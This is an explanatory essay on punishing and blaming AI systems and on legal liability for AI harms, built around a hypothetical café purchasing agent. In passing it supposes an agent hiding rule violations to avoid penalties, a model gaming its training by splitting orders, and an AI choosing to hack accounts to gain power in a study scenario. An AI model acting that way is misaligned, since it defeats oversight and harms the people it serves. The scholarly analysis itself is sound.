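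## Blaming or punishing the system itself

The café owner who lost her savings during Tomás's shift may not care how the bank staffed its night desk, and may want something done to the program that placed the orders. The bank could retrain the program, cut off its access to accounts with low balances, or shut it down. Engineers routinely do these things to faulty software, and nobody calls that punishment. Sparrow thinks that only a being that can suffer can be punished, so nothing done to the program could count as punishment.

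### Whether punishment has to hurt

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defined punishment by five features. It involves pain or other consequences normally considered unpleasant, it responds to a breach of legal rules, it falls on the supposed offender, other people impose it deliberately, and they do so with legal authority. A bank that shuts down its own program isn't punishing it in this sense, because the bank has no legal authority to punish. A court could order the shutdown, but if the program feels nothing, the first feature still seems to be missing.

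Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, offer several replies, one of which relies on the word "normally". Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, wanted a court to find him sane and send him to prison, and prison was still a punishment for him. But Breivik was an exception because prison is normally unpleasant for human beings, whereas deletion isn't normally unpleasant for programs.

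On one view, things can go badly for something that feels nothing. The philosopher Philippa Foot thought that a living thing flourishes or fails according to the way of life of its kind, so drought is bad for a tree. By analogy, damage that stops a program from working could be bad for the program. Joel Feinberg took a narrower view, on which a thing has interests of its own only if it has at least a rudimentary capacity for thought. Even if Foot is right, this kind of harm doesn't seem to be enough for punishment, since a gardener who stops watering a tree because it dropped a branch on someone isn't punishing the tree.

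Their best reply is to separate the conviction from the sentence. A court could declare that a program had broken a rule and shown too little regard for people's interests, without claiming that any sentence would hurt the program. This would keep part of what criminal courts do, but whether that part is worth keeping depends on what punishment is for.

### What each purpose of punishment needs

Legal theorists usually give several reasons for punishing people, and each requires something different of the target.

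| Purpose | How it is supposed to work | What the target needs |
|---|---|---|
| Retribution | Wrongdoers get what they deserve | Guilt, and something to lose |
| Deterrence | The threat of a penalty makes offending a bad bargain | The ability to foresee a penalty and avoid it |
| Incapacitation | The offender can't do it again | Nothing, as long as someone can stop it |
| Reform | The offender changes | The ability to learn |
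| Public condemnation | The community declares that the act was wrong | Conduct that deserves the declaration, and people to hear it |

Sparrow's premise is plausible only for retribution. Abbott and Sarch imagine a murderer who is now too infirm to offend again and whose punishment will remain a complete secret. Punishing him would protect and deter nobody, so the only reason left to do it is that he deserves it. Suppose the bank secretly deletes the café program and starts an identical copy a minute later. This achieves nothing unless deletion is bad for the program.

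It is harder to say whether a program must be able to feel in order to have something to lose. If it is trying to win discounts, losing access to suppliers thwarts it, and someone with a desire-based theory of harm could call that a loss. Abbott and Sarch think AI systems have no interests, so a court could not treat one unjustly by punishing it more than it deserved. But if no penalty could be too harsh for a program, it is hard to see how it could deserve any particular penalty.

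Deterrence doesn't require suffering. Suppose that an agent gains $g$ by breaking a rule, faces a penalty with probability $p$, and would lose $L$ if the penalty came. The threat deters it when

$$pL > g$$

A purchasing agent might be able to save 600 euros by ignoring a spending rule. The bank catches half of such violations and bans the agent from the supplier for a month, which would cost it 2,000 euros in discounts. The expected loss is $0.5 \times 2{,}000 = 1{,}000$ euros, more than the 600 saved, so an agent that planned ahead would obey the rule. It would need to understand the threat and pursue future discounts, but it wouldn't need to dread anything.

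In 2019, Abbott and Sarch thought it likely that AI systems would not respond to punishment. Agents built on language models can now read a rule and the penalty for breaking it, and take both into account when they plan. But that doesn't make threats a good way to control them. If the agent could hide its violations well enough to cut the chance of a penalty to 20%, the expected loss would fall to 400 euros and breaking the rule would be profitable again. People also have a reason to hide their offences, but engineers can try to give the agent less to hide by directly reducing its pull towards discounts, whereas nobody can rewrite a person's motives.

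Abbott and Sarch expect most of the deterrence from punishing an AI system to work on people. If a court orders the destruction of a valuable program, which other legal scholars have called the "robot death penalty", its owner loses money, and other companies have a reason to be careful. This could work, but fining the owner would have the same effect more directly.

A target doesn't need a mind to be incapacitated, since people quarantine infected cattle and ground faulty aircraft. The difficulty with software is deciding what to stop. A prisoner is in one place, but shutting down one bank's agent leaves the same model running for the developer's other customers.

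Retraining looks most like reform. The "penalty" in training is a number that engineers use to make the model less likely to repeat what it did. The model doesn't have to anticipate the penalty or mind it. But if it learns only that single orders above 500 euros score badly, it may place 19 smaller ones instead. Reform in a fuller sense means coming to see why the act was wrong, and the best evidence of that would be better behaviour in a situation the model wasn't trained on.

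Public condemnation is addressed mainly to people. The legal scholar Christina Mulligan has argued that revenge against a robot may be necessary to give its victims psychological satisfaction. Abbott and Sarch take this argument seriously but worry that acting on it amounts to giving in to a mob. They cite the philosopher David Lewis, who thought that satisfying a crowd's unjust demand for blood is itself unjust, even if it is prudent. Condemning a program also implies that it is an actor on a level with a human being. A published finding that the orders were wrong, with an account of who allowed them, would vindicate Ines without implying that.

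### Resentment towards something that feels nothing

People can blame someone without punishing them, and most blame is only anger or a reproach. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, indignation and guilt reactive attitudes, because they are reactions to the attitudes that people show one another. If a stranger steps on your hand, it hurts just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt. You resent him only if he did it out of contempt, or perhaps if he didn't care where he put his feet.

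On that account, whether Ines's resentment fits depends on whether the program could have given weight to her rent. A program that had the rent in its records and spent the money anyway could be said not to care about Ines, since not caring doesn't require feeling. But a falling rock doesn't care either, and indifference is offensive only in someone who could have taken another person's interests into account. The capability standard does better here than the sentience standard.

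Someone who resents a friend also wants the friend to see what he did and be sorry. The program could write Ines a faultless apology that correctly explains why it was wrong to risk her rent. But if it feels nothing, it cannot be sorry, and if it keeps no record of the conversation, it won't even remember apologising. Her criticism could still be useful, because it might change what the program does or what the bank allows, but any hope of remorse would be in vain. Those who think remorse is the whole point of blame, as some followers of Strawson do, will conclude that only a being that can feel deserves blame.

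### The retribution gap

People may want to punish someone even when nobody is a suitable target. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, a paper from 2016, argues that this will happen more and more often:

1. When an agent causes harm, people look for someone to punish for it, either the agent or someone responsible for the agent.
2. Robots will cause more and more harm as people use them for more things.
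3. So people will want to punish robots, or the people who make them.
4. Often neither the robots nor their makers will deserve it.
5. If people want to punish someone and nobody deserves it, there is a retribution gap.
6. So the spread of robots will create retribution gaps.

For the first step, Danaher relies on evidence that people are quick to see events as the work of an agent, that every known society punishes, and that people will punish those who break a group's rules even when doing so leaves the punishers worse off. Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley's experiments suggest that people who claim to favour deterrence tend in practice to fit the penalty to how blameworthy the offender was. The second step holds even if robots are safer than people, as long as they do enough work. A worker had already died in an accident with a robot at a German car factory in 2015.

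The fourth step is more open to dispute. Danaher accepts that makers sometimes deserve punishment, but thinks their blame will often be too slight to match the harm, especially when many people share it. That seems right, though it doesn't account for a manager who knew of the danger and approved the release anyway.

A strict retributivist could say that there is no gap, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher agrees that no injustice of that kind occurs, but he worries about what people will do with their unsatisfied desire for retribution.

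People might take out their anger on the machine. In the television comedy *Fawlty Towers*, a hotel owner whose car breaks down shouts at it and thrashes it with a branch. If people attributed enough of a mind to robots, punishing the robots might satisfy everyone. Danaher replies that a retributivist should object, because people would only be fooling themselves. He also points out that companies would have a reason to encourage this, since they could build robots to draw the blame that the companies deserved.

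Another suggestion is to hold a company's senior managers responsible for their robots, as armies hold commanders responsible for their troops. Danaher thinks this might work, but warns that it can be unfair. In 1946 the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for crimes his troops committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of the crimes. A rule that required the commander to know about the danger would be fairer but would sometimes leave nobody to punish.

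Danaher expects three effects. First, people will look for scapegoats. Second, they may lose trust in the law if courts keep finding nobody to blame, and some may take matters into their own hands. Third, those who think punishment should aim only at preventing harm will find more people willing to listen. Something like the second effect has happened. After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans owned by a different company, Waymo, and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation.

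### Convicting a program of a crime

Most serious crimes require both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, proposed three ways of applying this to AI:

- **Perpetration via another.** If an adult sends a five-year-old to deliver drugs, the adult commits the crime. In the same way, someone who uses an AI system to steal is the thief.
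- **Natural and probable consequence.** A programmer or user who didn't intend the crime, but should have foreseen it, can be liable for negligence. The same model covers people who use a system for one crime when it goes on to commit another.
- **Direct liability.** If the system itself meets every element of the offence, the law can convict it. Hallevy sees no important legal difference between doing this and convicting a company.

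The first two approaches blame people and extend familiar law. Only direct liability would make the program itself a defendant, and it is needed only if the other two fail. Abbott and Sarch looked for cases in which they would, beginning with the Random Darknet Shopper, an art project that spent 100 dollars in bitcoin each week on an online marketplace and had its purchases delivered to a Swiss gallery. In 2015, after it had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, the police seized it. They later returned it to its creators with everything except the Ecstasy. The creators had set it to buy from the dark web, so a prosecutor would have had people to charge.

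Abbott and Sarch then imagine a program that buys class materials for Harvard students. Its makers test it carefully and have lawful aims, but it learns from students' discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material, and students die. Abbott and Sarch call this a Hard AI Crime because nobody intended the deaths or could reasonably have foreseen them. They exclude cases in which people set out to do something criminal, because the law can deal with those. For example, some legal systems convict a burglar of murder if he startles a homeowner who then dies of a heart attack, and a hacker whose program unexpectedly shuts down an electricity grid could be liable on the same principle.

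For the hard cases, they consider how a program could be convicted without a guilty mind of its own. A court could attribute its developers' state of mind to it, as courts attribute employees' states of mind to a company, but in a Hard AI Crime the developers have no guilty state of mind to attribute. A legislature could instead create offences that require no guilty mind. Such offences are usually unfair to people and might not be unfair to a program, but they would weaken the message that a conviction means someone did something culpable.

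Their most interesting proposal is to define intention and knowledge by what they do. Someone who intends an outcome watches for ways to bring it about and adjusts when it becomes less likely. Someone who knows something relies on it in planning, and says yes when asked whether it is true. Neither definition mentions feeling, so we can apply them to the café program. If the supplier had run out of coffee at midnight, the program would presumably not have looked for another way to empty Ines's account, so by the first definition it didn't intend to leave her with nothing. But it could see her balance, and if someone had asked whether the last order would use up the money, it would probably have said yes, so by the second definition it emptied the account knowingly.

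Using a harm as a means counts as intending it. Abbott and Sarch describe a car that aims to reduce shadows on the road to improve its driving scores, and steers towards pedestrians because they cast shadows. Abbott and Sarch would say the car hits the pedestrians on purpose, even without any hostility towards them.

Prosecutors could apply these definitions without reading the program's code, by testing how it behaves when circumstances change. But meeting the definitions shows only that the program aimed at something or knew something. Abbott and Sarch add that a guilty program must also be able to take account of human interests and legal requirements, and must act in a way that gives them too little weight. They call this legal culpability and deny that it amounts to moral responsibility.

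Abbott and Sarch show that a criminal law for programs could make sense, but they recommend against it. Trials would need expensive expert evidence. Punishing a program may harm the innocent people who own it or depend on it. Legislators would have to give programs some form of legal personality, and imposing duties on programs might lead to granting them rights. People might also come to expect programs to understand more than they do. These are mostly predictions, and Abbott and Sarch offer no figures for them. The stronger reason is that they find few benefits that measures with fewer drawbacks would not also provide.

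They would rather create new crimes for people, such as recklessly misusing an AI system or failing to test and monitor it. They also suggest that anyone who creates or uses one might have to register a Responsible Person, who could face punishment for a Hard AI Crime. This proposal is hard to reconcile with their own objection that strict criminal liability for developers punishes the innocent. If the Responsible Person is guilty only when she neglects specific duties, the objection no longer applies, but the proposal then doesn't cover cases in which everyone did their duty.

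### How people assign blame

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner had people compare the minds of thirteen characters, including a baby, a dog, a robot and God. The answers varied along two main dimensions, which the researchers called agency (the capacity for things like planning and self-control) and experience (the capacity for things like pain and pleasure). People linked deserving punishment mainly to agency and deserving protection from harm mainly to experience. They rated God high in agency and very low in experience, so ordinary people seem able to imagine the "pure agent" that Floridi and Sanders found barely credible.

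Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked directly about punishment. They recruited 3,315 US residents online and gave each a story from medicine or war in which an AI program, a robot or a human being caused harm, either under human supervision or autonomously. Participants rated the agent's responsibility, its awareness of what it was doing and how much punishment it deserved, on four-point scales. Those who read about a machine also said what punishing it would achieve. The averages were:

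| | AI program or robot | Human being |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility (0 to 3) | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Deserved punishment (0 to 3) | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness (0 to 3) | 0.54 | 1.92 |
| Punishing it would deter it (−2 to 2) | −0.75 | Not asked |
| Punishing it would achieve retribution (−2 to 2) | −0.89 | Not asked |
| It could learn from its wrongdoing (−2 to 2) | 0.55 | Not asked |

On average, people wanted to punish machines somewhat, but doubted that punishment would deter the machines or give them what they deserved. They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need to pay for the harm it did. The kind of agent accounted for about 16% of the variation in how much punishment people wanted. A second, demographically representative sample of 244 people gave similar results.

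People disagreed widely around the average of 1.42. The standard deviation was 1.28, larger than it would be if the answers were spread evenly across the scale, so many people must have chosen the ends. Many wanted no punishment at all. People who thought a machine could learn from its wrongdoing were no more inclined to punish it than people who didn't ($r = -0.02$), which counts against the researchers' suggestion that the wish to reform machines may explain why others wanted punishment. Those who thought punishment would deter the machine were more inclined to punish it ($r = 0.34$). The survey asked only about deterring the machine, so it doesn't show whether people would punish a machine to make its manufacturer more careful.

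When a person and a machine share a task, the person sometimes takes more of the blame. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about cases in which a car with both a human and an automated driver killed a pedestrian. When both drivers had made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human. The paper was published in 2020 as *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*. The researchers concluded that juries might be too lenient towards faulty automation and that national safety rules might work better. Other experiments on automated driving have found more blame for the machine, so the pattern does not always hold.

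In experiments with AI agents, how people assign blame depends heavily on who chose the harmful act. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 50 people about a user who asks an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking into bank accounts. On separate scales from 0 to 100, people gave the AI an average of 78 for blame and the user 45, a moderately large difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation ($d = 0.66$).

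In a second study, with about 160 people, Carro and Lagnado varied how much the system decided for itself:

| Who decided | Blame on the AI | Blame on the user | Size of the difference ($d$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user chose both the goal and the hacking | 47 | 87 | 0.96 |
| The user chose the goal, and the AI chose the hacking | 74 | 50 | 0.48 |
| The AI chose both, in order to gain power | 73 | 49 | 0.44 |

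People shifted blame to the AI once it chose the means, and the blame hardly changed when it also chose the goal. This resembles how people divide blame between someone who gives an innocent errand and someone who commits a crime while running it. But when Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, participants saw the human as more of a cause than the AI, even when each made the same decision.

### Whether blaming the AI protects its maker

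Carro and Lagnado's evidence suggests that blaming an AI system need not reduce the blame on the company that made it. When they added the developer to the story, participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm. They then saw the user as less of a cause, but not the AI. People sometimes hold the company more responsible than the AI. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) describes a study of manipulative chatbots in which, for one scenario, 22 participants held the company responsible, 8 the model and 2 the user. Some participants thought the company's warnings about errors were an attempt to deflect blame.

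The results change when people have to divide a fixed total of fault, as juries in many American states do. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 US participants as mock jurors. Each read two of four cases, which included a leaked manuscript and an AI agent that deleted a business's files. The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and the jurors divided the fault again among the other three.

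About 36% of the jurors blamed the AI in at least one case. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting the files and gave the company none, on the grounds that the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35% but reasoned that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to.

Once the AI was out of reach, its share often went to someone other than the company. Three jurors who had started with identical answers about the leaked manuscript ended up far apart:

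| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another juror afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| A third juror afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror moved all the AI's fault to the company. The second raised everyone's share in proportion. The third raised the victim's and user's shares and reduced the company's, although the facts hadn't changed. In 73% of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, some of its fault moved to the victim or the user. Much of that was rescaling, but in 27% the victim or the user gained more than rescaling would explain.

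Ines is both the user and the victim. If a juror treated her as the third juror treated the people in the manuscript case, her share of the fault would rise from 45% to 70%. Under a rule that reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault, she would receive 2,820 euros instead of 5,170.

The experiment doesn't show how much fault the company would have received if nobody had mentioned blaming the AI, because every juror first had the chance to do so. It does show that jurors who blame a program don't reliably see this as blaming the company behind it. Describing the program as an independent agent might therefore help the bank's defense.

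### What these experiments can settle

Studies like these can test claims about human behaviour that philosophers and lawyers rely on. Danaher's argument starts from the prediction that people will want to punish machines, and Lima and colleagues found that many do. Mulligan's argument depends on revenge against robots being satisfying, but Lima and colleagues' participants mostly expected that punishing machines would not achieve retribution, which makes such satisfaction less likely. Both results come from people reading short stories about strangers, and real victims may react differently.

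If 36% of mock jurors blame an AI system, that doesn't show whether it deserves blame. Even someone who agrees with Strawson that practices of blame are the foundation of responsibility will want those practices to respond to relevant facts, and they sometimes don't. The studies Danaher cites found that people held a robot less responsible when it looked less human or explained what it was doing. Appearance has nothing to do with guilt, and while an explanation might excuse a person who had a good reason, merely announcing an action doesn't.

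Whether people perceive feelings in a machine also seems to explain little of the blame they give it. Two thirds of Nguyen and colleagues' participants gave the AI systems they used in daily life the lowest possible score for both pain and pleasure. The fault participants assigned to the AI was only weakly linked to those scores ($\rho = 0.11$) and to perceived agency ($\rho = 0.12$). This suggests that people don't need to think a program can suffer before they blame it. It doesn't show that they are right to blame it, and a defender of the sentience standard could say they are making the same mistake as the man who thrashed his car.

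The findings are more useful for predicting when people will blame the wrong party. If Ines's bank gives its purchasing agent a human name and face, and has it apologise to customers in the first person, some customers may blame the agent for losses that the manager caused. An investigator who knows this can ask customers and witnesses what they saw the agent do before asking whose fault they think it was.

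## Assigning legal liability to developers, deployers and users

A court can order someone to pay for a harm without deciding whether the system that caused it is a moral agent. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards, but the airline then refused the discount. It argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee recounts in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025).

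A German court reached a similar result in June 2026, when it held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. Google had argued that users can check the summaries and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both defences and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*).

English courts may give warnings more weight. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed panel of judges, lawyers and academics, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It isn't binding, but English judges have adopted the panel's earlier statements. According to A&O Shearman's summary, *AI liability*, a court would probably treat a chatbot's statements as the company's own if the company presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. A clear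 label and a disclaimer make this outcome less likely.

The Taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes about AI, but Ines's contract with her bank may not help her. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Ines could argue that she never authorised the orders, since a small café doesn't need 9,400 euros' worth of coffee. The supplier could answer that she had connected the program to her account and let it buy. American law has not yet settled the question, but according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, the outcome may depend on how much authority the customer delegated, whether her setup gave sellers reason to rely on it, and which confirmations the program asked for.

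### An injury to someone who agreed to nothing

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) distinguishes people who choose to rely on an AI agent from outsiders it harms. An outsider has no contract to sue under, so she depends on the general rules of liability. A second hypothetical accident shows how those rules differ.

Ines makes pancakes outside the café on a portable gas stove, and she has entered the stove's model in the program's settings. The program finds a bulk discount on gas cartridges and orders a type that doesn't fit her stove, although the supplier's page lists the stoves it fits. Ines forces a cartridge in without reading the label. Gas leaks and catches fire, and a customer, Lena, suffers serious burns. Her medical bills and lost earnings come to \$700,000, and a court values her pain and suffering at \$300,000, so her total loss is \$1 million.

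The developer's tests had shown that the model ignored compatibility notes when a discount was large, and the developer had told the bank about this. The bank had built a filter that blocked mismatched products, but a manager switched it off because customers complained about blocked orders. The cartridges work safely in the stoves they are made for, so their manufacturer did nothing wrong.

### Negligence

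Negligence is carelessness that makes someone legally liable for the harm it causes. In England and most of the United States, Lena would have to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused her injury, and that the harm was foreseeable.

To decide what reasonable care requires, American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Someone is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

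$$B < P \times L$$

Here $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $L$ is the size of the loss and $P$ is how much the precaution lowers the probability of that loss. Suppose that, across all the bank's customers, the yearly figures for a \$1 million injury of this kind are:

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Chance of the injury | Expected harm | Cost plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | \$0 | 4% | \$40,000 | \$40,000 |
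| Compatibility filter | \$15,000 | 1% | \$10,000 | \$25,000 |
| A person checks every order | \$600,000 | 0% | \$0 | \$600,000 |

The filter lowers the chance by three percentage points, which is worth $0.03 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 30{,}000$ dollars a year, twice what it costs, so switching it off was careless. Hiring people to check every order would save another \$10,000 but cost \$585,000 more, so the bank was not careless in doing without them. So if the bank had kept the filter on and the one-in-a-hundred loss had still fallen on Lena, she would have no claim against it in negligence.

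Unpredictable behaviour affects this calculation through $P$, because a court uses the probability that a careful company would have estimated beforehand. If nobody had reason to think the model ignored compatibility notes, a careful bank might have put $P$ at 0.1%. The expected harm would then be \$1,000, so a \$15,000 filter would not seem worth the money. That argument would fail here because the developer had warned the bank.

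The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in the magazine Noema that a developer that carries out the standard tests and safety training is unlikely to be liable when someone gets round its safeguards, even if its engineers knew the safeguards would probably fail. The victim has to identify a well-established precaution that the developer neglected and prove that it would have prevented the injury.

Proving that is a problem of causation. Lena must show that she would probably have escaped injury if the filter had been on. Language models involve some randomness, so engineers could replay the same order many times. Suppose the program orders the wrong cartridges in 160 of 200 runs without the filter and in 40 of 200 runs with it. If the filter never causes a wrong order, the probability that its absence made the difference is

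$$\frac{0.80 - 0.20}{0.80} = 75\%$$

That is more likely than not, so Lena can recover the full \$1 million. If the filter had let the order through in 100 runs, the figure would be 37.5%, and she would get nothing under the ordinary test, even though switching off the filter had raised her risk.

Such replays are possible only if the bank kept its records. The Taskforce thinks English judges could draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep records left the facts uncertain. It also lists simulations with different inputs or safeguards as possible evidence. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains another route to proving causation, called material contribution. When several parties each carelessly contributed to one harm, and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient for it, a claimant may need to show only that each contributed materially. The Taskforce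 sees no reason in principle to exclude AI from this rule.

The bank will also say that Ines caused the fire by forcing the cartridge in. Forcing it in probably reduces the bank's share of the blame without removing it, because customers can be expected to use what a purchasing agent buys for them.

A duty of care is harder to establish further up the supply chain. According to the Taskforce, the maker of a tool that helps radiologists read scans may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool made dangerous errors radiologists would struggle to notice. A company that builds a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for uses it could not foresee, because people can use such a model for almost anything. Lena has a better case than most against the developer because its own tests had revealed the fault.

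Foreseeability also depends on how broadly a court describes the harm, as it did with the 19 coffee orders. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce's view that the developer, the deployer or both would very probably be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless "acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The word "kind" helps Lena, because a court needn't ask whether anyone foresaw this particular cartridge and stove.

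On the Taskforce's account, the more a system does by itself, the more likely its developer is to be liable. The capability standard suggests instead that responsibility should move to the system as it becomes more capable. Negligence law follows the design control standard, but also requires that the people in control could have known about the danger.

### California's ban on blaming the machine

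The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in its defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The section leaves defendants free to present evidence on causation and foreseeability, and on the fault of anyone else. If Lena sued in California, the bank's arguments would fare like this:

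| What the bank might argue | May it argue this? |
|---|---|
| The model chose those cartridges by itself, so the bank isn't liable | No |
| A careful bank could not have expected a model to ignore a compatibility note | Yes |
| The filter would have let this order through anyway | Yes |
| Ines forced the cartridge in | Yes |

The first two arguments rely on much the same facts, but the first treats the program as a separate actor, while the second concerns what the bank should have known. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, repeated another committee's prediction in May 2025 that the bill would stop defendants from arguing that an AI system had acted unforeseeably. Business groups objected that the bill might exclude relevant evidence, and the final text protects exactly the kinds of evidence they listed. An AI system's unpredictability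 can therefore still defeat a negligence claim in California, provided the defendant argues that it could not reasonably have foreseen the harm.

The Senate committee knew of no case in which the forbidden defence had succeeded, so section 1714.46 rules it out before a court accepts it. Claimants still have to prove every element of their claims. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper from Stanford's legal informatics centre that argues for the same principle, that autonomy alone should not create a responsibility gap. That seems right, but the gaps that worried Matthias came from a lack of knowledge and control, which section 1714.46 doesn't remedy.

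### Product liability

Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. According to *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a commercial seller in the United States is liable for injuries from foreseeable uses of a product with a defective design, a manufacturing flaw or inadequate instructions and warnings. In principle, the seller is liable even if it was careful. In practice, many courts find a design defective only if a reasonable alternative was available, so much of the Hand formula still applies. Lena would point to the \$15,000 filter as that alternative. American courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product at all.

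The European Union has settled that question. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985, software is a product. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), the introductory text adds that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. So does a company that puts its own name on a product. The bank sells the purchasing agent under its own brand, so it is liable as a manufacturer, and the software company is liable as the maker of a defective component. Lena would have to prove three things:

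1. The program was defective, meaning it did not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect.
2. She suffered damage of a kind that the Directive covers.
3. The defect caused the damage.

The claimant doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. A court must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after release, so the maker can't avoid liability just because the product learned a behavior later.

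Opaque models make the defect and the causal link hard to prove, and the Directive makes proving them easier. If Lena presents a plausible claim, a court can order the bank to disclose relevant evidence, and if the bank refuses, the court must presume the program defective. The court must also presume a defect if she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The bank may try to rebut each presumption.

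The manufacturer's best remaining defence is to prove that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. Showing that AI is unpredictable isn't enough, because the defence fails if any available test would have found the fault, and here one did. If no test would have found it, the result depends on the country. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists nine countries that keep the defence in their laws or drafts, including Germany and the Netherlands. Finland's draft leaves it out, so a Finnish victim would recover damages even for a fault that nobody could have discovered.

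The Directive doesn't cover Ines's lost 9,400 euros, because it doesn't apply to money that disappears from an account. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. If the fire had also destroyed her espresso machine, she could not claim for that either, because she used it only for business. A bank can't exclude its liability to Lena by contract, but it may still be able to exclude its liability to Ines for the coffee.

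The rules apply to products that companies first place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A purchasing agent that the bank launched in November therefore stays under the old law. The Directive works only through national legislation. By August, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had passed theirs, and eight more countries had published bills. Nicolas (2026) tells German readers in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

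EU directives no longer bind Britain. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only when it is built into a physical product, such as a self-driving car, so in Britain Lena would probably have to rely on negligence. In July 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, announced a review that will consider whether software alone should count as a product.

Product liability follows the design control standard more closely than negligence does. It holds liable those who made the product or sold it as their own, usually regardless of what they knew.

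### Liability for employees

Under the rule of vicarious liability, an employer must pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. The claimant has to prove that the worker committed a legal wrong closely enough connected with the job. Lena can use this rule without mentioning the program. The manager carelessly switched off the filter while doing his job, so the bank owes her damages for his negligence.

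It is less clear whether the bank could be liable for the *program* in the same way. Suppose it kept the filter on and every employee was careful. A human buyer who ignored the supplier's compatibility note would have been careless, and the buyer's employer would have to pay. But legal duties bind only persons. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* compares telling AI systems to follow the law with telling cows to follow it. A program that owes no duty can't breach one, so the bank has no wrong to answer for. The Taskforce draws that conclusion for English law.

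*Insuring emerging risks* suggests that courts could plausibly extend the American rule to AI agents acting for their designers or users. They would need a standard for the program's conduct, and the obvious one is whether a reasonable person in the same job would have bought those cartridges. Under that standard, Lena would recover \$1 million from the bank although nobody there had done anything wrong. Without having to believe that the program deserved blame, the court would judge its conduct by what a capable agent should have noticed, as the capability standard suggests, but the organisation that controlled the program would pay.

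English law already has a narrower way to reach that result. Some duties are non-delegable, so whoever owes one remains liable even after handing the work to someone else. A hospital owes such a duty to its patients, and an employer owes its staff a safe system of work. If a hospital uses another company's diagnostic tool with all reasonable care and the tool harms a patient, the hospital may still have to pay, and can then ask the company to contribute. If the fire had burned Ines's barista instead of a customer, Ines might have been liable in the same way.

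### Strict liability for dangerous activities

If a neighbour's tiger bites off someone's hand, the neighbour must pay, however good the cage was. The same goes for harm caused by blasting with dynamite. Weil's essay *Your AI Breaks It?* uses both examples to explain the American rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and carry large risks even when people are careful. The claimant must show that the activity was abnormally dangerous and that its particular danger caused the harm.

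Weil argues that this rule should cover developing the most advanced AI models. It almost certainly wouldn't cover buying supplies for a café, which is common and rarely hurts anyone, so Lena would get nothing under it. The case for applying the rule to advanced models has become stronger as they have become able to break into well-defended computer networks, but this is not yet settled law.

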